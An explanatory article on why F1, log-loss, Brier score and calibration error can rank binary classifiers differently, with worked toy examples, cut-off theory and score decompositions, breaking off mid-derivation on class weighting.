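# Why the classifier with the best F1 score may not be the best calibrated: log-loss, calibration and small test sets

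## What do F1, log-loss and calibration each measure?

A binary classifier sorts items into two classes: a positive class, such as spam or harmful requests to a chatbot, and a negative class that holds everything else. Most modern classifiers first compute a probability that an item is positive, then turn that probability into a yes or a no. F1 summarizes the yes-or-no decisions, while log-loss summarizes the probabilities. Calibration is a narrower property of the probabilities than log-loss, and describes how well they match observed frequencies. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 80% of the items it gives a probability of 0.8 are positive.

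A developer choosing among several trained classifiers will usually rank them by such a measure. Christen, Hand and Kirielle warn in *A review of the F-measure* that different measures can lead to very different choices, so the measure should match the purpose. Following one item through a classifier and noting where each measure is taken helps show how these choices differ.

### From a text to a score to a label

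Many text classifiers are fine-tuned neural networks. To fine-tune a network, a developer takes one that has already learned general patterns of language from a large body of text and trains it further on a smaller set of examples correctly labelled for the task. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) gives a practical reason why this method remains common. On all the paper's benchmarks, small fine-tuned networks matched or beat prompted large language models in accuracy, at a tenth to a hundredth of the running cost.

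*From Perceptions To Evidence* (2026), a study of AI-written text in Turkish news media, describes a typical set-up, which adds one new layer to BERT, a language model that condenses each text into 768 numbers. For each class, the new layer multiplies each number by a separate weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. Training then adjusts the new layer and the whole of BERT together. Developers can also add such a layer to a much larger language model. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) compares this approach with training the model to follow an instruction to classify the text.

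The sum that comes out of the last layer is a logit. It can be any number, positive or negative. With two classes only the difference between the two logits matters, so one number *z* is enough, and the sigmoid function turns it into a score *s* between 0 and 1:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a logit of 1.39 gives 0.8, and a logit of 6.91 gives 0.999. The last two scores are both above 0.5 and look fairly close on a scale from 0 to 1, but the logit for 0.999 is about five times as large as the logit for 0.8.

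To decide on a label, the classifier compares the score with a cut-off and labels the item positive if the score is at or above it. The default is often 0.5, as in *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026), which predicts students' results from their activity on a learning platform, but 0.5 is not always the best value. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (Ferrer, 2022) gives the rule from decision theory that the best cut-off is the harm of a false alarm divided by the sum of the harms of a false alarm and a miss. If missing a harmful request is nine times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the cut-off should be 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. The rule holds only if the scores are calibrated, which is one reason to care about calibration even when users see only the label.

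Developers split their labelled data into three parts. They use the training data to set the network's weights. They use the validation data to choose which of several networks to keep, how many passes over the training data to make, and where to put the cut-off. They use the test data only to estimate how well the finished system works. The training data must be kept separate because a network does better on examples it has trained on than on new ones. *Probability calibration*, a guide from the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, points out that a correction fitted on the training examples would push scores closer to 0 and 1 than they should be. The test data are kept separate from the validation data because a version can be chosen partly by luck. If a developer tries twenty versions and keeps the one with the best validation result, that version probably won in part because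 the validation items happened to suit it, and its validation result will then overstate how well it works on new items.

### Counting decisions: precision, recall and F1

Once every test item has a label, there are only four things that can have happened to it. The table that counts them is the confusion matrix:

| | Classifier's label: positive | Classifier's label: negative |
|---|---|---|
| **Truth: positive** | true positives (TP) | false negatives (FN) |
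| **Truth: negative** | false positives (FP) | true negatives (TN) |

Precision is the share of the positive labels that are right, and recall is the share of the true positives that the classifier found:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Each is easy to raise at the expense of the other. A classifier that labels everything positive has a recall of 1, and one that labels only the single most obvious item positive will usually have a precision of 1. F1 combines the two in their harmonic mean:

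F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. With a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, the ordinary average would be 0.55, while F1 is 0.18. For tasks with more than two classes, scikit-learn's *Metrics and scoring* distinguishes macro-averaging from micro-averaging. Macro-averaging takes the plain mean of the per-class F1 values, so a rare class weighs as much as a common one. Micro-averaging pools the counts of all classes before computing a single F1.

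F1's formula leaves out true negatives, and *Pandora's Regret* (2026) notes that critics often object to this. The omission helps when positives are rare, because a million easy negatives cannot inflate the score. But it also gives the two kinds of error unequal weights that nobody chose. Ferrer compares classifiers that each make 250 mistakes on 500 positive and 500 negative items. F1 is 0.80 if all the mistakes are false alarms, 0.75 if half are false alarms and half are misses, and 0.67 if all are misses. For a given number of mistakes, F1 favours the classifier that labels more items positive. Ferrer recommends specifying how much harm each kind of error does and minimising the total, which is sound when someone can quantify the harm, but F1 is the usual fallback when nobody can.

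F1 also depends on prevalence, the share of items that are truly positive. Labelling everything positive gives an F1 of 0.67 when half the items are positive and 0.18 when a tenth are. An F1 of 0.70 is therefore poor in the first case but may be respectable in the second.

F1 uses the scores only to determine which items are above the cut-off, and this is its most important property for the comparison with log-loss. With a cut-off of 0.5, a positive item that scores 0.51 and one that scores 0.999 each count as one true positive.

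### Grading probabilities: log-loss and the Brier score

Log-loss uses the score itself. For each item, take the probability that the classifier gave to the class that turned out to be true, take its natural logarithm, and reverse the sign. Log-loss is the average over all N items. With *y* = 1 for a positive item and *y* = 0 for a negative one, the formula is:

log-loss = −(1/N) Σ [ y ln s + (1 − y) ln(1 − s) ]

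A lower log-loss is better, and 0 is perfect. An item whose true class was given a probability of 0.999 adds 0.001 to the sum. A probability of 0.8 adds 0.22, 0.5 adds 0.69, 0.2 adds 1.61 and 0.001 adds 6.91. A probability of 0 makes the loss infinite. Developers usually minimise this same quantity, called cross-entropy, when they fine-tune a classifier.

Ferrer considers log-loss's steep penalty a merit, because a system that occasionally assigns a probability of 0 to a tumour that is present should probably not be in use, and an infinite loss reflects that. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, worries instead that most datasets contain some mislabelled items, and a single one can have a large effect on the log-loss. Both points are right, and which matters more depends on how far one trusts the labels.

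Log-loss, like F1, needs a baseline. A classifier that ignores its input does best by giving every item the prevalence, π, as its score. Its log-loss is then −π ln π − (1 − π) ln(1 − π), which is 0.693 (ln 2) when half the items are positive and 0.325 when a tenth are. Ferrer recommends dividing a classifier's log-loss by this baseline, so that a value above 1 means the classifier does worse than always predicting the prevalence.

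The Brier score is a gentler relative. It is the average squared distance between score and truth:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (s − y)²

No single item can add more than 1 to the sum, however wrong its score. Comparing Brier scores between papers requires checking the convention, since some authors add up the squared distances for both classes. *RCProb* (2026) does this and notes that the result for a binary task is twice the value from the formula above.

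Log-loss and the Brier score are both proper scoring rules. A scoring rule is a function that assigns a penalty to a stated probability once the outcome is known. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define it as proper if, whatever the true distribution of outcomes Q may be, no other forecast P has a lower expected penalty than Q itself:

S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q

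The rule is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. Waghmare and Ziegel trace the idea to Brier, who in 1950 looked for a scoring method that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. scikit-learn uses the borrowed phrase "truth serum" for rules with this property.

Expected log-loss is lowest when the classifier's score equals the true probability. Suppose an item is positive with true probability *q* and the classifier gives it the score *s*. The expected loss is −q ln s − (1 − q) ln(1 − s). Its slope with respect to *s* is (s − q) / (s(1 − s)), which is negative below *q*, zero at *q* and positive above it, so the loss is lowest only at s = q. The expected Brier score has slope 2(s − q), so it is also lowest only at s = q.

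Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, illustrates this with an email that is spam with probability 0.7. Predicting the true value, 0.7, gives an expected log-loss of 0.611 and an expected Brier score of 0.210. Predicting 0.9 raises them to 0.764 and 0.250, and predicting 0.5 raises them to 0.693 and 0.250. Both measures are lowest at the true probability, but 0.5 has a lower log-loss than 0.9, while their Brier scores are equal. More generally, as Waghmare and Ziegel stress, proper scoring rules may rank imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data, and all real classifiers are imperfect.

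Accuracy, the share of correct labels, is a much weaker test of the probabilities. In the spam example, every score from 0.5 upwards leads to the label "spam", which is right 70% of the time, so accuracy is the same for 0.7, 0.9 and 0.999. Roitman concludes that accuracy is not a proper rule. Ferrer is more exact and treats it as proper but not strictly proper, because the true probability always gets the best expected accuracy, but many wrong probabilities get the same result.

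### Calibration, the reliability diagram and ECE

Calibration is a property of groups of items. In symbols, a classifier is perfectly calibrated if

P(y = 1 | s = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1

that is, if among all the items with score *p* the share of positives is *p*. A single item is either positive or not, so one score of 0.7 cannot be right or wrong by itself. In Lane's example, ten items all have a confidence of 0.7, the classifier gets seven of them right, and it is perfectly calibrated on that set.

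Real classifiers seldom give the same score twice, so the usual calibration check groups items with similar scores. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins, often ten of equal width, and computes the average score and the share of positive items in each bin. A reliability diagram plots the share against the average score. If the classifier is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. If it is overconfident, its scores are more extreme than the observed frequencies. The points then fall below the diagonal on the right, where items with scores around 0.9 may be positive only 70% of the time, and above it on the left. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that these diagrams do not show how many items each bin holds, so a large gap may involve very few items.

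Expected calibration error (ECE) takes the number of items into account. It is the average gap between the two numbers, with each bin weighted by its share of the items:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × | share of positives in bin b − average score in bin b |

where n_b is the number of items in bin b. An ECE of 0.05 means that the stated and observed frequencies differ by five percentage points on average.

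There are two versions of ECE. The formula above is the original, for binary tasks. Guo and colleagues use a version for any number of classes, which compares the classifier's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to the class it predicts, with the share of predictions that are correct. The two versions can give different results. Suppose a classifier scores ten items 0.8, of which 7 are positive, and ten items 0.2, of which 1 is positive. Both groups contain fewer positives than their scores imply, and the binary ECE is 0.10. But the classifier's confidence is 0.8 on every item and it is right on 7 + 9 = 16 of the 20, or 80%, so the confidence version is 0. Ferrer regrets that some papers apply the confidence version to binary problems, where the original would detect this kind of miscalibration.

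Neither version measures how well a classifier separates positive items from negative ones. If 60% of the items are positive, a classifier that gives every item 0.6 has an ECE of 0 but can't tell the two classes apart. ECE is also sensitive to the choice of bins and tends to be too high on small test sets. Log-loss can't replace it, because a low log-loss may reflect good calibration, good separation of the two classes, or some of each.

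### Twenty items, two models

An invented test set of 20 items, 10 of them positive, is enough to set the measures against each other. The cut-off is 0.5.

Model A gives ten items a score of 0.999, of which 9 are positive, and the other ten a score of 0.001, of which 1 is positive. Model B gives ten items a score of 0.8, of which 8 are positive, and ten items a score of 0.2, of which 2 are positive.

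For F1, model A has 9 true positives, 1 false positive and 1 false negative, and model B has 8, 2 and 2:

- A: F1 = (2 × 9) / (2 × 9 + 1 + 1) = 18/20 = 0.90
- B: F1 = (2 × 8) / (2 × 8 + 2 + 2) = 16/20 = 0.80

For log-loss, model A gave the true class a probability of 0.999 on 18 items and of 0.001 on the other 2. Model B gave it 0.8 on 16 items and 0.2 on 4:

- A: (18 × 0.0010 + 2 × 6.9078) / 20 = 13.834/20 = 0.692
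- B: (16 × 0.2231 + 4 × 1.6094) / 20 = 10.008/20 = 0.500

For ECE, each model has two occupied bins of ten items:

- A: ½ × |0.9 − 0.999| + ½ × |0.1 − 0.001| = 0.099
- B: ½ × |0.8 − 0.8| + ½ × |0.2 − 0.2| = 0

The table adds the Brier score and a third "model" that assigns every item a probability of 0.5. This model labels every item positive because the cut-off rule counts 0.5 as positive.

| | F1 | Log-loss | Brier score | ECE |
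|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.692 | 0.100 | 0.099 |
| Model B | 0.80 | 0.500 | 0.160 | 0 |
| 0.5 for every item | 0.67 | 0.693 | 0.250 | 0 |

Model A labels 18 of 20 items correctly, but its total log-loss is 13.83, barely below the 13.86 it would get by giving every item a probability of 0.5. The two items it got wrong, a positive item scored 0.001 and a negative item scored 0.999, contribute 13.82 of that total. Better scores on the other 18 items would therefore barely reduce it.

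The Brier score gives the same ranking as F1 here. Like log-loss, it is strictly proper and uses the scores rather than the predicted labels, but its penalty for each of A's two errors cannot exceed 1. The disagreement between F1 and log-loss is therefore partly about how heavily to count a rare, extreme mistake, and not only about whether to measure decisions or probabilities.

Someone who needs only labels at a cut-off of 0.5 would choose model A, which makes two mistakes where model B makes four. If a moderation team instead sends every item with a score between 0.1 and 0.9 to a human reviewer, the reviewer sees nothing with model A, and both mistakes go through. With model B, the reviewer sees all twenty items, which is safe but saves no work. Model A separates positives from negatives more cleanly, but model B gives more accurate probabilities.

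## Is the model with the lower log-loss always the better calibrated one?

The model with the lower log-loss is not always the better calibrated one. Log-loss is the sum of a calibration error and an error that depends on how well the scores separate positive items from negative ones. A model that separates the classes well can therefore have the lower log-loss even if its scores match the observed frequencies less closely than another model's.

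### Splitting log-loss in two

Take all the items that share a score *s*, and let *c* be the fraction of them that are positive. For model A in the 20-item example, the upper group has s = 0.999 and c = 0.9. The average log-loss in such a group is

−c ln s − (1 − c) ln(1 − s)

If the classifier had stated the true frequency *c* instead of *s*, the average would have been

H(c) = −c ln c − (1 − c) ln(1 − c)

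This second quantity is the entropy of the label within the group. It is 0 when all the items in the group have the same label, and it peaks at 0.693 when half of them are positive. Subtracting it from the first quantity leaves the extra loss that comes from stating *s* when the frequency is *c*:

KL(c ‖ s) = c ln(c / s) + (1 − c) ln((1 − c) / (1 − s))

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the frequency and the score. It is 0 when s = c and positive otherwise, because log-loss is strictly proper. Averaging over all groups, with each group weighted by its size, gives

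log-loss = average KL(c ‖ s) + average H(c) = calibration error + refinement error

The same equation holds for expected log-loss on unlimited data, where *c* becomes the true probability that an item with score *s* is positive. For the two example models, the upper and lower groups mirror each other, so one group is enough for the calculation:

- A: calibration error = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.999) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.001) = 0.367, and refinement error = H(0.9) = 0.325
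- B: calibration error = 0, and refinement error = H(0.8) = 0.500

Model A has the lower refinement error because nine in ten items in each of its groups share a label, compared with eight in ten for model B. But its log-loss is higher overall because it assigns a probability of 99.9% where the true rate is 90%.

The Brier score splits in the same way, into a calibration error, the average of (s − c)², and a refinement error, the average of c(1 − c). Model A has a calibration error of 0.010 and a refinement error of 0.090, while B has 0 and 0.160. A's overconfidence raises its Brier score by less than its better separation lowers it.

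The calibration error in this equation differs from ECE, which treats a gap of ten percentage points the same wherever it occurs. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is 0.020 for a score of 0.6 where the frequency is 0.5, but 0.367 for model A's gap, which is also about ten points. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, prove that ECE fits a decomposition of this kind only if it uses squared gaps, and the matching loss is then the Brier score. Subtracting ordinary ECE from log-loss therefore does not give the refinement error.

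Weather forecasters worked out the decomposition for the Brier score first. Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, credits Sanders (1963) with splitting the score into calibration and refinement. In 1973, Murphy split refinement into the variance of the outcomes, which no forecaster can influence, minus a term for how well the forecaster tells occasions apart. Yates shows why the variance matters by comparing two diagnosticians with different patients. The first has a Brier score of 0.13 on patients of whom 10% have the disease, and the second has 0.23 on patients of whom 45% do. Always predicting the prevalence would have scored 0.09 and 0.25 respectively, so the second diagnostician is more skilled despite having the worse score.

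*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extends the split to every strictly proper scoring rule and any finite number of classes. Bröcker acknowledges that DeGroot and Fienberg had already done this for two classes.

### What relabelling can repair

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, give a second description of the two errors. Let *g* be any function that replaces each score with another number between 0 and 1. Then

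refinement error = the lowest log-loss that g(s) can reach, over all functions g

calibration error = the log-loss of s, minus that lowest value

The two descriptions agree because relabelling must give all items with the same score the same new score, and the best new score is the true frequency among those items. For the items that model A scores at 0.999, that frequency is 0.9. Relabelling model A's scores as 0.9 and 0.1 lowers its log-loss from 0.692 to 0.325. Model B's scores already equal the frequencies, so no relabelling can bring its log-loss below 0.500. In *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, Siegert proves the corresponding result for the Brier score: Murphy's calibration term equals the Brier score before recalibration minus the Brier score after it.

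On this view, refinement does not depend on whether the scores are sensible as probabilities. Yates imagines a stock analyst who forecasts 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on for days when the Dow Jones will rise, and 0.1, 0.3 and so on for all other days. These are absurd as probabilities, but their refinement error is 0 because anyone who knows the code can turn them into perfect forecasts.

Allowing every function *g* makes sense only with unlimited data. On a real test set, few items share a score, so a function could map every positive item's score to 1 and every negative item's to 0. The refinement error would then appear to be 0, and the entire log-loss would count as miscalibration. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (Ferrer and Ramos, 2024) warns against this and recommends fitting the relabelling on data other than the items used to measure the loss. Berta and colleagues reduce the risk by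 allowing only a small family of functions. But if the family is too small to undo the miscalibration, part of the calibration error will be counted as refinement error. Any measured split therefore depends on the kind of relabelling the developer tried.

### A useless calibrated model and a useful miscalibrated one

The classifier that gives every item a score of 0.5 has no calibration error on the 20 items, but its refinement error is 0.693, the highest possible when half the items are positive.

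*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) uses this constant score to show that refinement error has two sources. In its example, two kinds of item are equally common, and 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second are positive. Even a classifier that predicted these probabilities would have a log-loss of 0.325, because an item's kind does not determine its label. The constant score adds 0.368 by ignoring the difference between the kinds.

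Suppose that model A's two groups are these two kinds of item. Its log-loss, 0.692, and the avoidable part of it, 0.367, are then almost the same as the constant's, but the remedies differ. Relabelling removes all of model A's avoidable loss but none of the constant's, because the constant puts all the items in one group. As Charpentier and Fernandes Machado point out, reducing that second kind of loss requires a score that retains more information about the input, and reducing the remaining 0.325 requires richer inputs or better data.

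A fourth classifier, model D, gives the 20 items the same labels as model A but with scores of 0.97 and 0.03. It is still overconfident, since only nine in ten of its labels are right. Its log-loss is −0.9 ln 0.97 − 0.1 ln 0.03 = 0.378.

| | F1 | Log-loss | Calibration error | Refinement error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.692 | 0.367 | 0.325 |
| Model B | 0.80 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
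| Model D | 0.90 | 0.378 | 0.053 | 0.325 |
| 0.5 for every item | 0.67 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

Model D has a lower log-loss than model B but is worse calibrated. B's refinement error is 0.175 higher than D's, so D can have that much miscalibration before its log-loss exceeds B's. Even if D's scores were as extreme as 0.992 and 0.008, its log-loss would be 0.490, still just below B's.

The three measures each rank the models differently. By F1, models A and D tie for first, followed by B and the constant. By log-loss, the order is D, B, A and the constant. By calibration error, B and the constant tie for first, followed by D and then A. A lower log-loss guarantees better calibration only between models with the same refinement error, such as A and D.

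Bröcker shows that the better-informed model does not necessarily have the lower log-loss. He calls one forecaster sufficient for another if someone could imitate the second by adding randomness to the first. Model A is sufficient for model B because, if we swap one in eight of A's high and low scores at random, on average 80% of the items in the high group and 20% of those in the low group will be positive, as in B. Bröcker proves that a sufficient forecaster separates the classes at least as well as the other under every strictly proper rule. But its total loss can still be higher if its scores are badly calibrated, which is why model A's total loss is higher than B's.

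### Judging by total loss or reporting calibration as well

Ferrer and Ramos argue that anyone comparing finished classifiers should use the total loss and ignore calibration metrics. They write that calibration is "neither necessary, nor sufficient" for probabilities to be useful. The constant score shows that it is not sufficient, and model D shows that it is not necessary. They also object to the common practice of reporting calibration error next to accuracy. If one classifier is more accurate and the other is better calibrated, these two numbers don't show which to choose, whereas total loss measures both properties on one scale.

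They found a case like model D among real image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, they compared RepVgg-a2, a network they had not recalibrated, with Resnet-20, one they had. Miscalibration accounted for about 20% of RepVgg-a2's log-loss and almost none of Resnet-20's. Yet RepVgg-a2 had the lower log-loss, at 0.092 of the baseline compared with 0.101 for Resnet-20. It also had the lower cost under all three sets of decision costs they tried, though one of those differences was tiny.

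Chidambaram and Ge show that comparing calibration without also reporting a total loss, such as log-loss, can mislead. They took an image classifier trained for a thousand classes and kept its predicted classes, but replaced its confidence on every image with its average accuracy on 10,000 held-out images. On the 40,000 test images, accuracy stayed at 85.1% and ECE fell from 0.094 to 0.002, compared with 0.026 for a standard recalibration method. The replacement therefore looked better on accuracy and ECE alone, although it had erased all differences in confidence between images. The standard method lowered log-loss from 0.65 to 0.57, but the replacement raised it to 1.45, partly because it spread the remaining probability evenly over the other 999 classes. A binary classifier does not have that last problem.

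Chidambaram and Ge nevertheless want researchers to report calibration, as long as they also report the total loss and derive the calibration error from that same loss. Their position is closer to Ferrer and Ramos's than it sounds, since neither pair would let calibration error alone decide which model is better. Ferrer and Ramos accept it as a diagnostic tool during development, when a developer can still act on the result. Recalibration reduced the log-loss of one of their speech classifiers from 1.97 times the baseline to 0.008 times. A developer who looked only at the total loss before recalibration might have discarded a nearly perfect classifier. ECE would have been a poor guide too, because it was only 0.086 before recalibration.

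Lane gives further reasons to assess calibration separately. People may need to combine the outputs of several systems, provide assurance for a safety-critical system, or decide how far to trust a stated probability. These reasons matter most when whoever receives the scores takes them at face value and cannot recalibrate them.

Log-loss is a weighted sum of the penalties for wrong decisions at every possible cut-off, as Ferrer and Ramos explain, so the model with the lower log-loss may still be worse at the cut-off that someone uses. Models B and D are an example. Suppose the penalty is 19 for missing a harmful request and 1 for blocking a harmless one, which puts the best cut-off at 0.05. Model B's scores are all above 0.05, so it blocks all 20 requests, including ten harmless ones, for a total penalty of 10. Model D lets through the ten requests that it scored 0.03, one of which is harmful,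 and blocks one harmless request, for a total penalty of 20.

Model D has a lower log-loss than model B but twice the cost. Ferrer and Ramos would compare the models on that cost directly, which works when the developer knows the cut-off in advance. Recalibrating D also helps, because with its scores relabelled as 0.9 and 0.1, D also blocks everything at this cut-off and its cost falls to 10, the same as B's.

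## How can F1 and log-loss rank the same two models in opposite orders?

F1 depends on the labels a classifier gives at one cut-off, while log-loss depends on how its scores would perform at every cut-off, so a change to the scores can improve one measure and worsen the other. For example, when positive items are rare, developers often give them extra weight in training, which raises the classifier's scores. More positives then reach the default cut-off of 0.5 and F1 usually goes up, but the scores now overstate how often items are positive, so log-loss gets worse.

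### Changes that leave F1 alone

F1 uses scores only to assign labels, so it doesn't change if scores shift without crossing the cut-off, even when the items on each side end up in a different order.

If the cut-off is 0.5, one such change is to multiply every logit by a number *k* greater than 1. A score of 0.5 corresponds to a logit of 0, so this pushes the other scores towards 0 or 1 without moving any across the cut-off. If an item's logit *z* has the wrong sign, its loss becomes ln(1 + e^(k|z|)), which is always more than k|z| and so grows without limit as *k* increases, while the loss on a correctly labelled item can fall no lower than 0. The multiplication can therefore make the log-loss of any classifier with at least one mistake arbitrarily high without changing its F1. For example, multiplying the logits of model B from the 20-item example by five turns its scores of 0.8 and 0.2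 into 0.999 and 0.001. Its F1 stays at 0.80, but its log-loss rises from 0.500 to 1.387.

Temperature scaling, a common way to recalibrate a classifier, divides all logits by one fitted number, so it can undo the stretching. It doesn't change F1 at a cut-off of 0.5, but it can change labels at other cut-offs. For example, an item scored 0.2 has a logit of −1.39. Halving that logit raises the score to 0.33, which is above a cut-off of 0.25.

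F1 also leaves out true negatives, so easy ones cannot inflate it. In *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure*, Sumpter (2026) counts this as an advantage over AUC, the area under the ROC curve. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive item scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. In a series of artificial datasets, he kept the difficult items equally difficult and increased the number of easy negatives from 100 to 10,000. AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.96, although the classifier was no better at classifying the difficult items.

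But easy negatives do affect log-loss, through their scores. Suppose 900 of 1,000 test items are easy negatives, and one classifier scores them all 0.01 while another scores them all 0.2. Both label these items correctly at a cut-off of 0.5, so the items don't affect either classifier's F1. They add 0.009 to the first classifier's log-loss and 0.201 to the second's. Suppose also that the second classifier is perfect on the remaining 100 items, while the first has an average loss of 1 on them, which is worse than scoring them all 0.5. The second classifier then has an F1 of 1, but the first has the lower log-loss, 0.109 compared with 0.201.

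### Log-loss as a sum over cut-offs

Each cut-off implies a view about how bad a missed positive is compared with a false alarm. Let *t* be the cut-off, and suppose that a miss carries a penalty of 1 − t and a false alarm a penalty of *t*. If an item is positive with probability *q*, the average penalty is q(1 − t) for labelling it negative and (1 − q)t for labelling it positive. The positive label has the lower average penalty exactly when *q* is greater than *t*. So *t* is the right cut-off for someone who thinks a miss is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm, which restates the earlier rule for the best cut-off. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) give a clinical example in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, where a doctor who treats every patient with a risk of at least 10% accepts up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary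 one.

Log-loss adds up these costs over all cut-offs. At cut-off *t*, an item with score *s* costs

- 1 − t if it is positive and s < t
- t if it is negative and s ≥ t
- 0 otherwise

Multiply this cost by a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)) and integrate over *t* from 0 to 1. A positive item is a miss at every cut-off above its score, so its integral runs from *s* to 1:

∫ₛ¹ (1 − t) / (t(1 − t)) dt = ∫ₛ¹ (1/t) dt = ln 1 − ln s = −ln s

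A negative item is a false alarm at every cut-off up to its score, so its integral runs from 0 to *s*:

∫₀ˢ t / (t(1 − t)) dt = ∫₀ˢ 1/(1 − t) dt = −ln(1 − s)

These are the two terms of log-loss. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) traces this way of writing proper scoring rules to Schervish (1989) and Buja and colleagues (2005). Other rules use different weights. For example, a constant weight of 2 gives the Brier score, since ∫ₛ¹ 2(1 − t) dt = (1 − s)².

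The weight in log-loss is 4 at a cut-off of 0.5, about 11 at 0.1 and about 101 at 0.01, and it rises in the same way towards 1. This is why confident mistakes add so much to log-loss. A positive item scored 0.001 has a loss of 6.91, and two-thirds of that comes from cut-offs between 0.001 and 0.1, which suit only people who think a miss is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm. The same cut-offs contribute about a fifth of the item's Brier score. Someone who will always use a cut-off of 0.5 may reasonably ignore that part of the loss, but a developer who does not know which cut-offs users will choose has more reason to care about it.

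Plaud and colleagues use the integral to measure log-loss when a classifier's scores are hidden. For each test item, they draw one cut-off t at random, find out only whether the score is above it, and multiply the penalty for any error by 1/(t(1 − t)). The average over many items and cut-offs equals the log-loss. They apply this to language models whose providers hide probabilities but let users add a constant to the logit of a chosen word. In a yes-or-no task, adding the constant moves the cut-off. The method gives a noisier estimate, especially for models that make confident mistakes.

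### The best cut-off for F1 is half of F1

A developer who wants a high F1 need not accept a cut-off of 0.5. To find the best one, let P be the number of positive items and L the number of items that the classifier labels positive. The denominator of F1, 2TP + FP + FN, equals P + L, so

F1 = 2TP / (P + L)

Now take *m* more items, of which a share *q* are positive, and change their label from negative to positive. This adds mq true positives and *m* positive labels:

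new F1 = (2TP + 2mq) / (P + L + m)

The new F1 is a weighted average of two numbers: the old F1, with weight P + L, and 2q, with weight *m*. It is therefore higher than the old F1 if 2q is, and lower if 2q is lower. To maximise F1, start with the items most likely to be positive and keep adding the next most likely ones as long as *q* is more than half of the F1 reached so far. When the process stops, every item labelled positive has a probability of at least half the final F1, and every other item has a probability of at most half of it. If the scores are calibrated, they equal these probabilities, so

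best cut-off = maximal F1 / 2

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that the best cut-off for calibrated scores is half the highest F1 those scores can reach. Their proof considers the effect of changing the label on a small slice of items. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, the best cut-off is never above 0.5. A calibrated classifier whose highest possible F1 is 0.6 needs a cut-off of 0.3 to reach it, and will usually get a lower F1 if the cut-off is left at 0.5.

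The theorem also reveals what F1 assumes about costs. F1 is at least *f* exactly when

(2 − f) × FN + f × FP ≤ 2P(1 − f)

so at that level of F1, a miss counts (2 − f)/f times as much as a false alarm. The ratio is 9 when F1 is 0.2, about 2.3 when it is 0.6 and 1 when it is 1. Applying the usual rule for the best cut-off to these costs gives f/2 again. Puthiya Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet (2015), in *Optimizing Pseudo-Linear Performance Measures*, show that maximising F1 is in general equivalent to minimising a total cost, but with costs that nobody knows in advance because they depend on the F1 that turns out to be attainable. A hospital or a moderation team has no obvious reason to care less about misses because its classifier has improved.

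Lipton and colleagues also point out that the label that maximizes F1 for an item depends on the other items in its batch, which isn't true when each type of error has a fixed penalty. An item with a probability of 0.1 should get a positive label if it is the most likely positive in its batch. But if there are many other items, all with a probability of 0.5, the maximal F1 is about 2/3 and the best cut-off is about 1/3, so the same item should get a negative label.

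Lipton and colleagues also consider an uninformative classifier, which gives every item the prevalence as its score, so every group of items has the same *q*. F1 starts at 0 and remains a weighted average of 0 and 2*q*. It therefore stays below 2*q*, and labelling more items positive always raises it. The best policy is to label everything positive, however rare positives are. They show the practical danger with a system that tags biomedical articles with any of 26,853 subject terms. If the system has lost the information it needs to recognise a rare term, maximising the average F1 over terms will make it attach that term to articles very often. Under log-loss, such a classifier does best by giving the term's true, low prevalence as its score.

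*Optimizing F-Measures* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2012) proves that, on unlimited data, no classifier can achieve a higher F1 than one that applies the best cut-off to the true probabilities. It also proves that any score that puts the items in the same order as the true probabilities can do equally well with a suitable cut-off. Calibration matters to this result only because it tells the developer where to put the cut-off. F1 with a tuned cut-off therefore rewards a good ordering of items, while log-loss also rewards good calibration.

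### One ordering, two sets of scores

Consider an invented test set of 1,000 items and a perfectly calibrated classifier that gives only three different scores:

| Score | Items | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.3 | 200 | 60 | 140 |
| 0.02 | 700 | 14 | 686 |

A cut-off of 0.5 gives positive labels to the first group only, and a cut-off of 0.25 gives them to the first two groups:

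- cut-off 0.5: F1 = 120 / (120 + 40 + 74) = 0.513
- cut-off 0.25: F1 = 240 / (240 + 180 + 14) = 0.553

Labelling everything positive gives an F1 of 0.236, so the maximum F1 is 0.553. Half of that is 0.277, which lies between 0.02 and 0.3, as the theorem requires. Every cut-off between those two values gives the same labels.

Now suppose that the developer leaves the cut-off at 0.5 and instead trains the classifier with triple weight on positive items. For an item that is positive with probability *q*, the expected loss in training is now −3q ln s − (1 − q) ln(1 − s). Setting its slope to zero gives

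s / (1 − s) = 3 × q / (1 − q)

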